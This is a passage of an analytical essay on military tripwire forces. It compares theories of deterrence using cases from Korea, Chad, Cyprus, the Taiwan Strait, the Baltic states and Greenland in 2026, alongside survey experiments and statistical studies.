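The United States has since reduced this force and moved it south. President Nixon withdrew one of two divisions in 1971. President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground combat troops but abandoned the plan in 1979. In 2003 the United States decided to pull the 2nd Infantry Division back from the border, and South Korean officials objected that this would remove the tripwire. The American headquarters moved in 2018 to Camp Humphreys, about 65 kilometers south of Seoul. An artillery brigade stayed north of the capital, and the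 main ground combat brigade now rotates in from the United States. An invader could now advance further before meeting American infantry. But the bases are still within range of North Korean missiles, and more than 100,000 American civilians live in the country, many around Seoul, so a full-scale war would still kill Americans early.

The current debate over American troops in South Korea is about how many to keep there. The United States has kept about 28,500 for most of the time since 2008. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was considering moving about 4,500 of them elsewhere, but the Pentagon denied the report. General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in Korea, argued that year that capabilities matter more than headcount and that his forces should be available for other problems in the region. In December 2025 Congress passed a defense law restricting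 the use of funds to reduce the force below 28,500.

By Schelling's reasoning, a cut of 4,500 American soldiers should hardly matter, because the remaining 24,000 are still far too many for Washington to abandon. Poast and Reiter would want to know which units were leaving and whether South Korea could replace them. They cite a 2021 report by RAND, an American research institute, that called the American force in Korea "modest" and concluded that North Korea would be most tempted to attack if it believed it could win a "seven day war" before reinforcements arrived.

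### The argument for forces that can fight

Poast and Reiter draw the general rule from Korea that troops deter only if they shift the local balance of power. They doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably push a patron into war, and they think a rival may attack even if it expects a response, provided it can finish before the response arrives. The troops do not have to be able to win, and slowing the invader for a couple of weeks may be enough, because that gives the patron time to send more troops and takes away the rival's hope of a quick fait accompli.

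The two authors also recognize cases where this would not work. North Vietnam fought on against large numbers of American troops because it was prepared for a long war. Troops in the wrong place would not deter an attack either. If Britain had stationed an army in Belgium before 1940, it would probably not have put the troops in the Ardennes, where the main German attack came. And a host that can already defeat an invasion doesn't need the patron's troops for that purpose.

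In their boldest case, the patron had no troops in place. In 1914 Germany planned to fight a two-front war by defeating France before Russia could mobilize, which required a rapid march through neutral Belgium. The fortress city of Liège stood in the way. Belgium's chief of staff had estimated in 1913 that defending it would take 60,000 men, but only about 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. Liège fell on 17 August, two days behind the German schedule.

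The two argue that a substantial British force in Belgium in peacetime would have prevented the war. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march through Belgium would certainly succeed against the Belgians alone but would be very difficult if the British army was there. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, estimated that attacking France directly from German territory would mean losing three months. German planners also worried about a 1913 Belgian law that was to expand the country's army from 180,000 to 250,000 men, but reassured themselves that this would take years. Without the prospect of a quick victory in the west, they argue, Germany would have restrained Austria in its quarrel with Serbia.

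Poast and Reiter think a token British force would have failed to deter Germany in 1914. Moltke expected Britain to enter the war anyway and assumed that its army would arrive too late to matter. In a well-known story, a British officer asked the French general Ferdinand Foch before the war what the smallest British force useful to France would be. Foch asked for a single soldier and promised to make sure he was killed. If Poast and Reiter are right, that soldier's death would have brought Britain into the war but would not have deterred Germany from invading France.

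The reading of the German generals is persuasive, but the counterfactual British garrison would have been hard to arrange. Belgium was neutral by treaty and could not easily have invited one. Filling the gap at Liège alone would have taken some 35,000 men, a large share of the army that Britain could send abroad. Germany would have seen them arrive and might have attacked sooner or changed its plan instead of giving up on war. The argument also relies on the generals and leaves out the civilians. On 1 August 1914, when a mistaken report suggested that Britain might stay out and keep France neutral, the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east, and Moltke had to talk him out of it. An unmistakable British commitment might have affected the Kaiser more than it would have affected Moltke.

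### Chad, Cyprus and the Taiwan Strait

Slack also worries about quick victories but thinks the important question is whether the rival can keep what it takes. He expects a tripwire to deter open war when the patron has the *capacity to escalate*, meaning it can send enough troops after the war starts to prevent the rival from taking or holding its objective. He assumes a patron has this capacity if it is at least twice as powerful as the rival after a discount for distance. If the two are closer to equal, the patron must have shown that it can rush forces to the host in time. He counts a force as a tripwire if the attacker outnumbers it by at least eight to one.

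His main case is Chad, a former French colony that Libya repeatedly tried to dominate. France was at least five times as powerful as Libya after adjusting for distance, and it had bases across the region. Yet it kept sending troops and withdrawing them, so Libya faced the same patron with and without soldiers in its path.

| Year | French forces in Chad | What Libya did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Large force arrived | Moved from open war to supporting proxies |
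| 1980 | Force left | Invaded and conquered Chad in under ten weeks |
| 1983 | Tripwire arrived | Stopped its open attack |
| 1984 | Tripwire left | Supported proxies, then returned to open war |
| 1986 | Tripwire returned | Stopped its open attack |

France's treaties, trade and record of intervention in Africa stayed roughly the same throughout, so they cannot explain these changes. Verbal warnings and military alerts elsewhere did not stop Libya either. In February 1986 the CIA estimated that Chad could fall in as little as two weeks without French help.

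The French soldiers protected only the part of Chad they were prepared to defend. France drew a line across the desert, first at the 15th and then at the 16th parallel, while Libyan troops remained in the north. In 1987 Chad's army, strengthened by Western weapons and rebels who had changed sides, drove the Libyans back and crossed into Libya. Libya then bombed airfields where French troops were stationed, which it had carefully avoided doing before. It aimed mostly at runways, but France came close to a wider war because of an offensive its host had chosen, which illustrates the danger of entrapment.

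In Cyprus, Greece had a tripwire force but lacked the capacity to escalate. Under the treaties that made the island independent, Greece kept 950 soldiers there and Turkey 650. In July 1974 the military government in Athens organized a coup against the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded with a division of about 20,000. The Turkish coast is about 40 miles from Cyprus, while Greek fighters lacked the fuel to fight over the island and return home. Turkey bombed the Greek soldiers in its opening strikes. Turkish forces also attacked their own ships, mistaking them for a Greek relief convoy. Within a month Turkey held 38% of the island.

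The Greek government did feel pressure to respond. It ordered reinforcements several times, but its commanders stalled because they thought a war with Turkey was unwinnable, and the regime collapsed within days. Hand-tying can therefore punish a leader for failing to respond without making a response possible. Turkey behaved differently around British troops, leaving Nicosia airport alone when British and United Nations soldiers held it and Britain threatened to defend it. Slack admits that this is weak evidence, because Turkish bombing had already damaged the runway and Turkish troops controlled the ground around it.

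In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, an American tripwire deterred Chinese landings only when American forces were near the target. The United States kept four destroyers in its Taiwan patrol, with one or two usually in the strait, against a Chinese military of more than two million. Mao wanted the Dachen Islands, which Chiang Kai-shek's forces held about 200 miles north of the usual patrol area. In August 1954 he ordered his commanders to attack only after making sure that no American ships or planes were nearby. China postponed landings planned for early September and 20 December because American warships had appeared. On 18 January 1955, with no Americans in the area, 10,000 Chinese troops took the neighboring island of Yijiangshan from a garrison of about 1,000 in two hours. The United States then persuaded Chiang to evacuate the Dachens.

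A tripwire that comes and goes can delay an attack without preventing it. It also has to be visible to deter an attack. In September 1954, Chinese shelling of Quemoy killed two American officers whose presence on the island was secret, and there is no sign that Mao knew they were there. In 1958 he knew that American advisers on Quemoy might die and ordered a much heavier bombardment anyway, although he limited the worst of it to a few days. When American warships then escorted supply convoys to within three miles of the island, the Chinese did not fire on the warships. On the second run they waited two hours after the supply ships had docked, to be sure the Americans were not coming closer, and then shelled the harbor.

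### Where the two accounts part

Poast and Reiter, like Slack, think that a patron needs real military power behind its promise, and they expect a tripwire to fail when the patron cannot send reinforcements. Slack also accepts that speed matters when the patron and its rival are close to equal in strength. They disagree about a patron that is much stronger but far away. Slack thinks that such a patron can take its time, because the soldiers' deaths have committed it and it will win in the end. Poast and Reiter think that the patron may decide that retaking the ground is not worth it and accept the loss.

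In the previous section's model, the dispute is over how much a quick seizure raises the patron's cost of war. Slack in effect claims that the increase is small for a much stronger patron. Another solution is a force that might delay the attack, preventing a quick seizure and so keeping the patron's costs from rising. With the earlier numbers, the chance that the patron responds is 35% if the delay works and 15% if it does not. The rival breaks even at 30%, so the force deters if it has better than a three-in-four chance of delaying the attacker, even if it would lose the battle.

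Chad is the best evidence for Slack, but critics can fairly question how he classifies the forces. In 1983 the French sent about 3,000 troops, with aircraft, to a desert where control of a few roads and airfields decided most battles. Poast and Reiter accept that a small force with good enough weapons can shift the local balance, so they could claim Chad as a success for their own theory. An eight-to-one ratio still leaves room for some quite capable forces. The Taiwan Strait case has the same problem because an invader had to cross water that the US Navy could dominate, and by March 1955 Washington was also threatening to use nuclear weapons. Mao's orders to avoid American ships are still the clearest evidence that a rival worried specifically about hitting the patron's forces, but it is unclear how much of that fear came from the likely political reaction and how much from the American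 carriers.

### The Baltic states

The two accounts lead to opposite advice for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members that border Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO agreed at its 2016 summit to station a multinational battalion of about 1,200 troops in each of the three and another in Poland. The same year, RAND published a war game in which 22 Russian battalions reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn, the Latvian and Estonian capitals, in about 60 hours. NATO would then have had to choose between a bloody counterattack, a nuclear threat and accepting defeat. RAND's analysts recommended about seven brigades, three of them heavily armored, which they thought could slow the Russians until help arrived.

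Poast and Reiter use the game as an example of a tripwire inviting a fait accompli. Slack objects that the game stopped too early. By his measure, after discounting for distance, the United States alone was 2.5 times as powerful as Russia, and NATO as a whole was more than five times as powerful. He argued that the deaths of American soldiers would rule out accepting defeat, and that Russia would foresee a war to drive it out. But in 2018 American units were moving around eastern Europe for short stays, and he thought Russia could wait for them to leave, as Mao had done at the Dachens. He recommended a permanent presence on the main invasion routes and patrols at unpredictable times.

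That argument rests on a war game without nuclear weapons, and Slack explicitly assumes that a conventional war between nuclear powers is possible. Russia could seize a strip of territory and threaten to use nuclear weapons against any attempt to retake it. This would make a counterattack far more dangerous for the patron than Libya ever could, and NATO's advantage in total power would help less.

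NATO governments have moved toward Poast and Reiter's position, especially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That year they agreed to expand the battalions to brigades where necessary. Germany began forming a permanent armored brigade in Lithuania in 2025, with about 4,800 soldiers planned by the end of 2027. Canada leads a brigade in Latvia, and Britain keeps a battlegroup in Estonia with the rest of a brigade on call at home. Most of the allied soldiers who would face a Russian attack now come from these countries rather than the United States. An attack would kill soldiers from several patrons at once, but the United States, the strongest patron, would have fewer losses to respond to.

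The 60-hour figure is also out of date. Russia has since sent much of its army to Ukraine, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, which makes it easier to bring help across the Baltic Sea. Russia is rebuilding its army, though, and NATO has warned that Russia could be ready for a large attack on allied territory by 2029, but the Kremlin denies planning one.

On 30 June 2026 NATO gave the region a second corps headquarters (The Straits Times, *US will stand with European allies in defence of Baltics*, 2026). The German-Netherlands Corps took command of two multinational divisions in Estonia and Latvia, which had previously been under a single headquarters in Poland. A military official said the change would let NATO bring in "mass at speed". At the ceremony, the American general Christopher Donahue said that deterrence comes from "boots in the mud" and promised that the United States would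 be there. The American and allied armies are also connecting their data so that one country's sensors can direct another's weapons along the whole eastern flank (Adamowski, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*, 2026).

A full corps commands 40,000 to 60,000 troops, but in peacetime it is mostly a staff with some specialist units. The brigades in place could slow an invasion more than the old battalions could, but would still need reinforcements to stop one. Some of those reinforcements would have to be American, and the New York Times has reported that the United States plans a major cut to the fighter jets and warships it provides for NATO operations in Europe.

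## Whether losses abroad bring the patron in: surveys, past attacks and statistics

The disagreement over the Baltic states is partly about whether a government and its voters would accept defeat after their soldiers die. The evidence includes public surveys about hypothetical invasions and a few real attacks that killed Americans abroad. Statistical studies compare how often rivals challenged countries hosting more and fewer American troops, but don't examine public opinion.

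### Survey experiments

Americans do not start out eager to fight for a host country. In 38 North's *Public Perceptions About What the US Would Do if North Korea Invaded* (2025), 37% of American respondents thought the United States should commit troops and air support if the North attacked the South. About 49% chose aid and intelligence, and 24% expected the United States to do nothing. (The shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.) The questions did not mention the American troops already in South Korea, and many respondents may not have known about them. Before an attack, a tripwire force can influence only the voters who know it is there.

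Political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested whether telling people about the troops makes a difference. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) describes their experiment. They recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including the number of American troops in the victim country, so the average difference in support between scenarios with and without a feature measures that feature's effect.

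| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervening (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim country | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops there | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
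| Intervention will probably fail | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

A few thousand soldiers changed opinion as much as tens of thousands, but neither changed it much. The similar effects fit Schelling's view that the size of a garrison hardly matters. He valued soldiers because they could do what a treaty could not, but among these respondents a treaty affected opinion at least as much. Treaties also seem to affect opinion outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally* describes an experiment with nationally representative samples in the United States, Britain, Russia, China, India and Brazil. An alliance with the victim affected support for sending troops,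 though less in the countries outside NATO.

The larger numbers in the table help explain the appeal of a fait accompli. A rival that seizes the host quickly makes an intervention bloodier and less likely to work. If the two effects simply add up, going from near-certain success with a few hundred casualties to probable failure with more than 10,000 would cut support by about 32 points, roughly ten times what the troops added.

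People who take paid surveys online don't represent the whole country, although that matters less for comparing scenarios than for measuring overall support. The more serious limitation is that Schelling's argument is about soldiers who die, and nobody in these scenarios attacked the American troops, who were in the country and could easily have been drawn into the fighting.

Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports two experiments in which hypothetical attacks on American contingents overseas increased support for escalation, but only modestly. The responses fit a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation. Other survey experiments, on confrontations between rival states, point more toward reputation and honor, so the motive is still in doubt.

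The public's motive matters because air strikes might satisfy a desire for revenge, but a public worried about its country's reputation for keeping promises should want the host defended.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes American military commitments abroad, promoted the two researchers' 2023 article, *The Tripwire Effect*, as showing that tripwires are misguided. Ward used milder words in a note on a workshop at Cambridge, calling the idea that such troops deter cheaply by assuring escalation "likely exaggerated". That is a fair reading, because the experiments find a real effect that is much smaller than Schelling's argument requires.

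Deaths also change how voters judge a leader who stays out. Michael Tomz, in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), gave Americans a scenario in which one country attacked its neighbor and the president threatened to push out the invaders, then did nothing. Respondents disapproved more strongly when they read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain. In their scenario, a prime minister threatened a terrorist group holding British soldiers and then backed down. Disapproval was higher when four British combat pilots had died.

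In both experiments the leader had failed to carry out a public threat, so the results measure the combined effect of the deaths and the broken promise on approval. A president who had promised nothing specific might lose less approval. Respondents who disapproved of the leader also did not necessarily want a war, and some of them might have disapproved of an intervention too.

Rachel Stein adds in *Vengeful Citizens, Violent States* (2019) that a public that believes in revenge is "a latent source of support for war", which leaders have to activate with carefully chosen rhetoric. A president who wants to fight can say that the soldiers' deaths must be avenged, while one who doesn't can call for calm, blame a local commander or announce an inquiry. If Stein is right, losing soldiers does more to help a willing leader go to war than to force a reluctant one to act, but tripwires are mainly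 meant to work on reluctant leaders.

Public support for retaliation also depends on the kind of harm an attack does. In controlled experiments, researchers showed 2,028 people television news reports of terrorist attacks, some of them cyberattacks, on critical infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and they did so by provoking anger. An attack that destroys expensive equipment but kills nobody might therefore produce much less support for retaliation.

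### Attacks that killed Americans abroad

Survey respondents know that nobody will die because of their answers. Evidence from real attacks doesn't have this problem, but such attacks are few and differ from one another in many ways.

| Attack | American deaths | What Washington did next |
|---|---|---|
| German submarines hit the destroyers *Kearny* and *Reuben James*, October 1941 | 126 | Kept escorting convoys and did not declare war |
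| Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | About 2,400 | Declared war the next day |
| Viet Cong attacked the base at Pleiku, South Vietnam, February 1965 | 8 | Bombed North Vietnam within hours and sent ground combat troops in March |
| Truck bomber destroyed the Marine barracks in Beirut, October 1983 | 241 | Withdrew the Marines from the city within about four months |
| Somali militia fought American forces in Mogadishu, October 1993 | 18 | Sent reinforcements, then withdrew by the end of March 1994 |

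In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt wanted to help Britain and knew how to use an incident. After a German submarine fired on another destroyer, the *Greer*, in September, he announced on the radio what newspapers called a "shoot on sight" policy. Yet the deaths in October brought no public outcry and no special reprisal. Naval recruitment fell by 15%, which suggests that the news frightened more young men than it enraged. In November Congress loosened the Neutrality Act to let American merchant ships carry guns and enter war zones, but the House vote was close. The case fits poorly with both Stein's account and Schelling's, because a skilled and motivated leader could not turn the losses into a war.

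In Beirut the Marines were part of a multinational peacekeeping force. President Reagan first said they would stay, and American ships and aircraft struck positions in the hills around the city. But pressure in Congress grew, Lebanon's army began to collapse, and in February 1984 Reagan moved the Marines to ships offshore. In Somalia, President Clinton increased the American commitment only long enough to withdraw safely. Neither president suffered a backlash for leaving.

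In these cases, the leaders' prior intentions explain the response better than the number of dead does. The United States greatly expanded its war in Vietnam after eight Americans died at Pleiku, but withdrew from Lebanon after 241 died in Beirut. Lyndon Johnson's advisers had been urging him to bomb North Vietnam before the attack on Pleiku. One of them, McGeorge Bundy, later compared such incidents to streetcars, meaning that another would soon have come along. The deaths at Pleiku affected the timing of Johnson's decision to bomb and how he could present it, but probably little else.

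Whether the patron can withdraw also matters. American troops could leave Lebanon and Somalia without an enemy following them. In the Atlantic, Americans could tolerate a naval conflict that occasionally killed sailors. After Pearl Harbor, the United States could not withdraw in the same way, because Japan had crippled its main Pacific fleet on American territory and was also attacking the Philippines, Guam and Wake Island.

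An overrun garrison in an allied country would fall somewhere between the five incidents, without closely matching any of them. The attacker would be an identifiable state, as at Pearl Harbor, and abandoning the host would be more humiliating than leaving Beirut, since the United States had no treaty to defend Lebanon. But unlike at Pearl Harbor, the patron's own territory would not be attacked, and the patron could accept a ceasefire and bring the survivors home.

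Pearl Harbor also shows that the certainty of a response is not enough to deter an attack. Japan's leaders expected a war with the United States, but hoped that quick conquests would make the fight so long and hard that the Americans would settle for less than victory. The losses brought the United States into the war on a huge scale, as Schelling would predict, but expecting a war had not stopped Japan from attacking, which is the failure Poast and Reiter warn about.

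Mueller (2024), in *A Return to US Casualty Aversion*, argues that an overwhelming desire to hunt down those responsible for the September 11 attacks drove the United States into Afghanistan and Iraq. He calls these wars an aberration in a country that is usually wary of casualties. If he is right, a rival should not expect every attack to provoke the anger of 2001. The wars also show that revenge can fall on the wrong target, since in Mueller's view the two regimes that the United States toppled had little or nothing to do with September 11.

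Once a war is under way, further deaths usually reduce support for it. During the war in Afghanistan, public support for continuing fell in countries that had sent troops when their own soldiers had recently died in combat. Deaths from accidents and other causes outside combat had no detectable effect. A tripwire therefore has to produce enough determination at the start to outlast the effect of later casualties.

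The table is biased because it includes only incidents in which somebody decided to attack. It omits any garrison that rivals left alone because attacking it looked certain to bring in the patron. The attacks that did happen should therefore overrepresent cases in which the attacker had reason to expect a weak response, such as attacks on peacekeepers whose government had little at stake. The withdrawals from Beirut and Mogadishu are good evidence that losses don't always bring the patron in, but not of how often losses would do so across all the places where patrons station troops.

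### Hosts with more and fewer American troops

Statistical studies can include years without attacks as well as years with them. They mostly measure general deterrence, by testing whether a rival starts a confrontation with the host at all. The usual data cover *militarized interstate disputes*, which range from threats of force through mobilizations and border clashes to war.

In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) asked whether it matters if American forces are on an ally's soil or only nearby. Keeping them nearby is part of *offshore balancing*, a strategy of holding forces at a distance and intervening only when necessary. Gartzke and Kagotani argued that flexibility weakens deterrence because a rival can't be sure that forces able to go anywhere in a region will come to a particular host's defense. If the rival's estimate differs from the host's, it may probe to find out.

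Their data cover 45 American allies in the decades after 1950. For each ally and year, they calculated the rate of deterrence failure as the share of the ally's rivals that started a militarized dispute with it. If one of an ally's two rivals challenged it, the failure rate for that year was 50%. They counted only established rivals, because peace between two countries with no quarrel is not evidence of deterrence. They also controlled for the local balance of power, how democratic each side was, the ally's trade with the United States, American election years and how long the peace had lasted.

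They measured American presence by converting troop numbers into personnel spending for each ally, then subtracting the growth of a wider budget benchmark from the growth of that spending. If spending on troops in one host grew by 2% while the benchmark grew by 6%, presence scored −4 for that year. They reasoned that a government shows its priorities through what it favors when money is short. For forces nearby, they added up the same measure for other locations, giving less weight to those farther away.

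A 100-point rise in presence lowered the odds of a challenge by about 9%, while a 100-point rise in nearby offshore forces tripled them. The predicted rate of deterrence failure fell from 25% to 9% as presence went from −100 to 1,200, and rose from 13% to 65% as the offshore measure went from −65 to 175. The local balance of power made no detectable difference, which supports the case for small deployments and counts against Poast and Reiter.

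These results are less useful for judging tripwires than they first appear. A score of 1,200 means that spending on troops in one host grew 1,200 percentage points faster than the benchmark. Spending can grow that fast when a patron goes from a hundred soldiers to over a thousand, but it hardly ever does at an established garrison. For the four-point gap in the example, the model implies that the odds change by less than half a percent. A large garrison that stays the same size for decades scores near zero or below. The study is better evidence for the deterrent effect of a sudden show of interest in a host than for that of a standing tripwire.

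Gartzke and Kagotani think the troops deter by showing how much the patron values the host, not by forcing the patron to fight. In Fearon's terms, the troops are a sunk cost. Slack objects that this approach overlooks hand-tying, which gives a cheap force its value.

In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues at RAND (2020) used yearly data on where the United States kept eight kinds of forces, including armored units, air defense batteries, fighters and aircraft carriers. They estimated the chance that one country would start a dispute with another, for each pair that could plausibly fight, based on the American forces in or near the target the year before. Using the previous year's forces helped exclude troops that the United States had sent because a fight was already coming. They also left out forces in countries where the United States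 was already at war.

| Type of force | What the RAND analysts found |
|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces, such as armored and mechanized units | The clearest deterrent effect, especially when they are in the region but not in the threatened host |
| Air defense artillery | A consistent deterrent effect, also mostly from nearby |
| Light ground forces, such as infantry and airborne units | More disputes when they are inside the host, though not more wars |
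| Air and naval forces | Little or no evidence of a deterrent effect |

The analysts suggest that forces deter less when they can leave more easily. An armored brigade takes weeks to move, while a carrier can be in another ocean by the end of the month. Light infantry inside the host is the closest of these categories to a tripwire, so the third row seems to count against Schelling's argument. But that result depends heavily on Japan, which for decades hosted large numbers of American light troops and had frequent disputes with its neighbors.

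Even if the pattern is real, it fits Slack's view that rivals facing a tripwire turn to methods short of open war, which would make disputes more common but not wars. The data contain few wars, though: of about 2,060 cases in which one country was in a dispute with another in a given year, 146 were at the level of war. Statistical models therefore provide a good deal of evidence about threats and shows of force, but much less about the invasions that tripwires are meant to stop.

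The two studies seem to contradict each other on forces near the host, which looked dangerous in one and helpful in the other. Part of the explanation is that one compared growth in spending, while the other counted armored units and aircraft and assumed that their influence faded with distance at different rates. The heavy forces in RAND's data were also mostly in Europe, where the Cold War allies fought no war with the Soviet bloc, while light forces were concentrated in East and Southeast Asia, where disputes were common. With only a few regions to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of tanks from the effect of being in Europe. The US Army also sponsored the RAND study, which found that the Army's heaviest units deter best, although its result for light troops was unfavorable to the Army.

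Frederick and colleagues also studied troops sent after a crisis had begun. About two-thirds of all international crises since 1946 escalated to major clashes or war, but little more than a quarter did when the United States sent forces to the region. No crisis escalated after it sent ground forces, and only one did after it sent air forces. The difference is large, but it rests on roughly two dozen deployments, and the countries the United States supported were no more likely to get what they wanted. Records from Saddam Hussein's government help explain why the type of force mattered. When Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1994, the regime feared American ground troops more than air strikes, because only ground troops could overthrow it.

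### Why a simple comparison misleads

Patrons send troops where they expect trouble, so simply comparing how often rivals attack hosts with and without those troops would give the wrong answer. Statisticians call this *selection bias*. The United States kept large forces in West Germany and South Korea because war seemed likely there, and almost none in places that nobody threatened.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose there are 200 hosts, half in dangerous regions and half in safe ones, and the patron's troops halve a host's yearly risk of attack wherever they are stationed. The patron puts troops in 80 of the dangerous hosts but only 10 of the safe ones.

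| | Risk without troops | Hosts without troops | Expected attacks | Risk with troops | Hosts with troops | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous regions | 20% | 20 | 4.0 | 10% | 80 | 8.0 |
| Safe regions | 2% | 90 | 1.8 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| All hosts | | 110 | 5.8 | | 90 | 8.1 |

Troops halve the risk of attack, which becomes clear when dangerous hosts are compared with each other and safe hosts with each other. The totals alone would wrongly suggest that troops nearly double the risk, because rivals attack 9% of the hosts with troops and about 5% of those without.

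Researchers try to make that kind of comparison with many characteristics at once. Frederick and colleagues used *propensity scores*, which estimate how likely the patron was to send troops to each host, given things like its disputes and alliances. They took these scores into account when estimating the effect of the troops. Gartzke and Kagotani checked whether failures of deterrence led the United States to send more troops afterward, and found no sign that they did.

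These methods correct only for what researchers can measure. American officials choose deployments partly on secret intelligence and their impressions of foreign leaders, which the data don't include. If that information is accurate, troops still end up in places more dangerous than the data suggest, and the studies will understate how well the troops deter attacks.

The bias can also run the other way. A patron tends to station troops in the countries it cares about most, and a rival may leave those countries alone because it knows the patron would defend them with or without a garrison. The soldiers then appear to have deterred attacks that the patron's interest prevented. Governments also avoid stationing small units in places they expect to lose. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

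It would help to have natural experiments in which a patron moved troops for reasons unrelated to the threat, but these are rare because governments usually consider the threat before moving soldiers. The closest examples are the US withdrawal from South Korea in 1949 and France's repeated deployments to and withdrawals from Chad, but each is a single case in which other things were also changing.

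### What reassures the host

A garrison also sends a signal to the host government, which may worry about being abandoned even when the rival has no plan to attack. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg argue in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022) that allies consider a force's capability as well as the resolve behind it. A few hundred soldiers may convince the host that the patron cares, but not that help would arrive in time. Long-range bombers have plenty of firepower, but they can fly home the same day. On this view, the most reassuring forces combine capability and resolve, such as sizable ground units that stay.

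This explains why the Baltic governments kept asking for brigades after they had battalions. If the token force had deterred as well as Schelling thought, they would have had little reason to want more. Their preference does not prove that brigades deter Russia better, since a host has reason to ask for as much protection as it can get at someone else's expense.

Patrons may not want hosts to feel completely safe. Gartzke and Kagotani point out that a host confident of protection can take a tougher line with its neighbors, and that the patron can use deployments to control this. Treaties are hard to rewrite, but a government can add or remove a few thousand soldiers in a year. A host that sees its garrison shrink may soften its stance, but its rival will also see the reduction.

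### Greenland, January 2026

In early 2026 the United States was in the position of the rival. President Trump had long wanted Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and the White House would not rule out taking it by force. In mid-January several European members of NATO sent soldiers there at Denmark's invitation, officially to prepare for Arctic exercises. France and Germany sent about 15 each. Norway, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and Britain sent fewer, and some countries sent only one or two officers. Denmark also sent more of its own troops.

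The European contingents could not have significantly delayed an American landing. Commentators soon described them as a tripwire, because any attack would have brought American troops into conflict with soldiers from half a dozen allies. Publicly, the governments that sent them spoke only of Arctic security and of showing Washington that Europe took it seriously.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the European troops had no effect on the president's decisions or on his goal of acquiring Greenland. Two days later, Trump announced tariffs on the eight countries that had taken part, including Denmark, starting at 10% in February and rising until there was a deal to buy the island. On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he would not use force. Later that day he announced the framework of a deal with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and dropped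 the tariffs. An agreement followed later in the year.

There is no public evidence that Trump ever intended to order an attack, so this doesn't show that a few dozen soldiers deterred the United States. In the same week, stock prices fell sharply, there was talk of European counter-tariffs, and members of his own party in Congress objected. Any of these could explain the change better than the soldiers do.

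It would be just as wrong to conclude that the deployment failed. Leavitt's denial carries little weight, because a government deterred by a token force would be very unlikely to admit it. The tariffs show that Washington noticed the soldiers and objected to them. The deployment may have pushed Trump toward economic pressure, or he may simply prefer tariffs in most disputes. The later agreement does not show whether the deployment worked, because NATO allies had strong reasons to settle whether or not anyone had sent troops. No one fired on the Europeans, so the episode did not show how Paris or Berlin would have responded if their soldiers had died.

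## Strategic weapons, oil plants and chip factories as tripwires

Governments have relied on soldiers to tie a patron to a host, but also on valuable assets such as nuclear bombs in European bunkers, oil plants in the Gulf and chip factories in Taiwan. Losing one of these assets could reduce the patron's wealth or power more than losing a battalion, but it would not necessarily bring the patron into a war.

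### What makes an asset work as a tripwire

The survey experiments suggest that deaths increase support for retaliation more than damage does, so it matters whether an attack would kill any of the patron's citizens. An attack on a plant with few foreigners inside can destroy it without killing any of them.

It also matters whether the asset carries the patron's flag. An attack on the patron's warship is an attack on the patron, whatever its voters think of the host. If the asset is a factory that belongs to the host, the patron has an interest in defending it but can still say that the attack was on another country.

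The patron can choose not to respond if it can replace what it lost within weeks, from stocks or other suppliers, but it has more reason to protect the asset beforehand if replacement would take years.

Finally, assets differ in whether a rival can seize them or only destroy them. A rival that captures a working oilfield gains income and leverage, and the patron can win the field back by fighting. If the rival destroys the asset, war cannot restore it, so a patron that retaliates must be acting out of anger, for its reputation or to prevent the next attack. In the earlier model, the asset's value therefore adds to the patron's stake *V* only to the extent that fighting would save it.

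| Asset | Patron's citizens at risk | Whose flag | Time to replace | Can a rival seize it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear bombs at European air bases | Yes, the crews who guard them | American | Short, since the United States has others | Perhaps, but it could not easily use them |
| Abqaiq oil plant, Saudi Arabia | Few | Saudi | Weeks, after the 2019 attack | Only by invading |
| Ras Laffan gas complex, Qatar | Few | Qatari, with foreign partners | Three to five years, after the 2026 attack | Only by invading |
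| Taiwan's most advanced chip factories | Few | Taiwanese | Years | The buildings, but probably not working production |

### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

Nuclear weapons should be the strategic asset that works best as a tripwire. They clearly belong to the patron, they are expensive to house abroad, and no patron would want a rival to capture one. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) tested whether stationing them in a host country deters attacks on it more than a public alliance alone does. In Fearon's terms, the alliance ties the patron's hands, while building bunkers and moving bombs abroad sinks costs.

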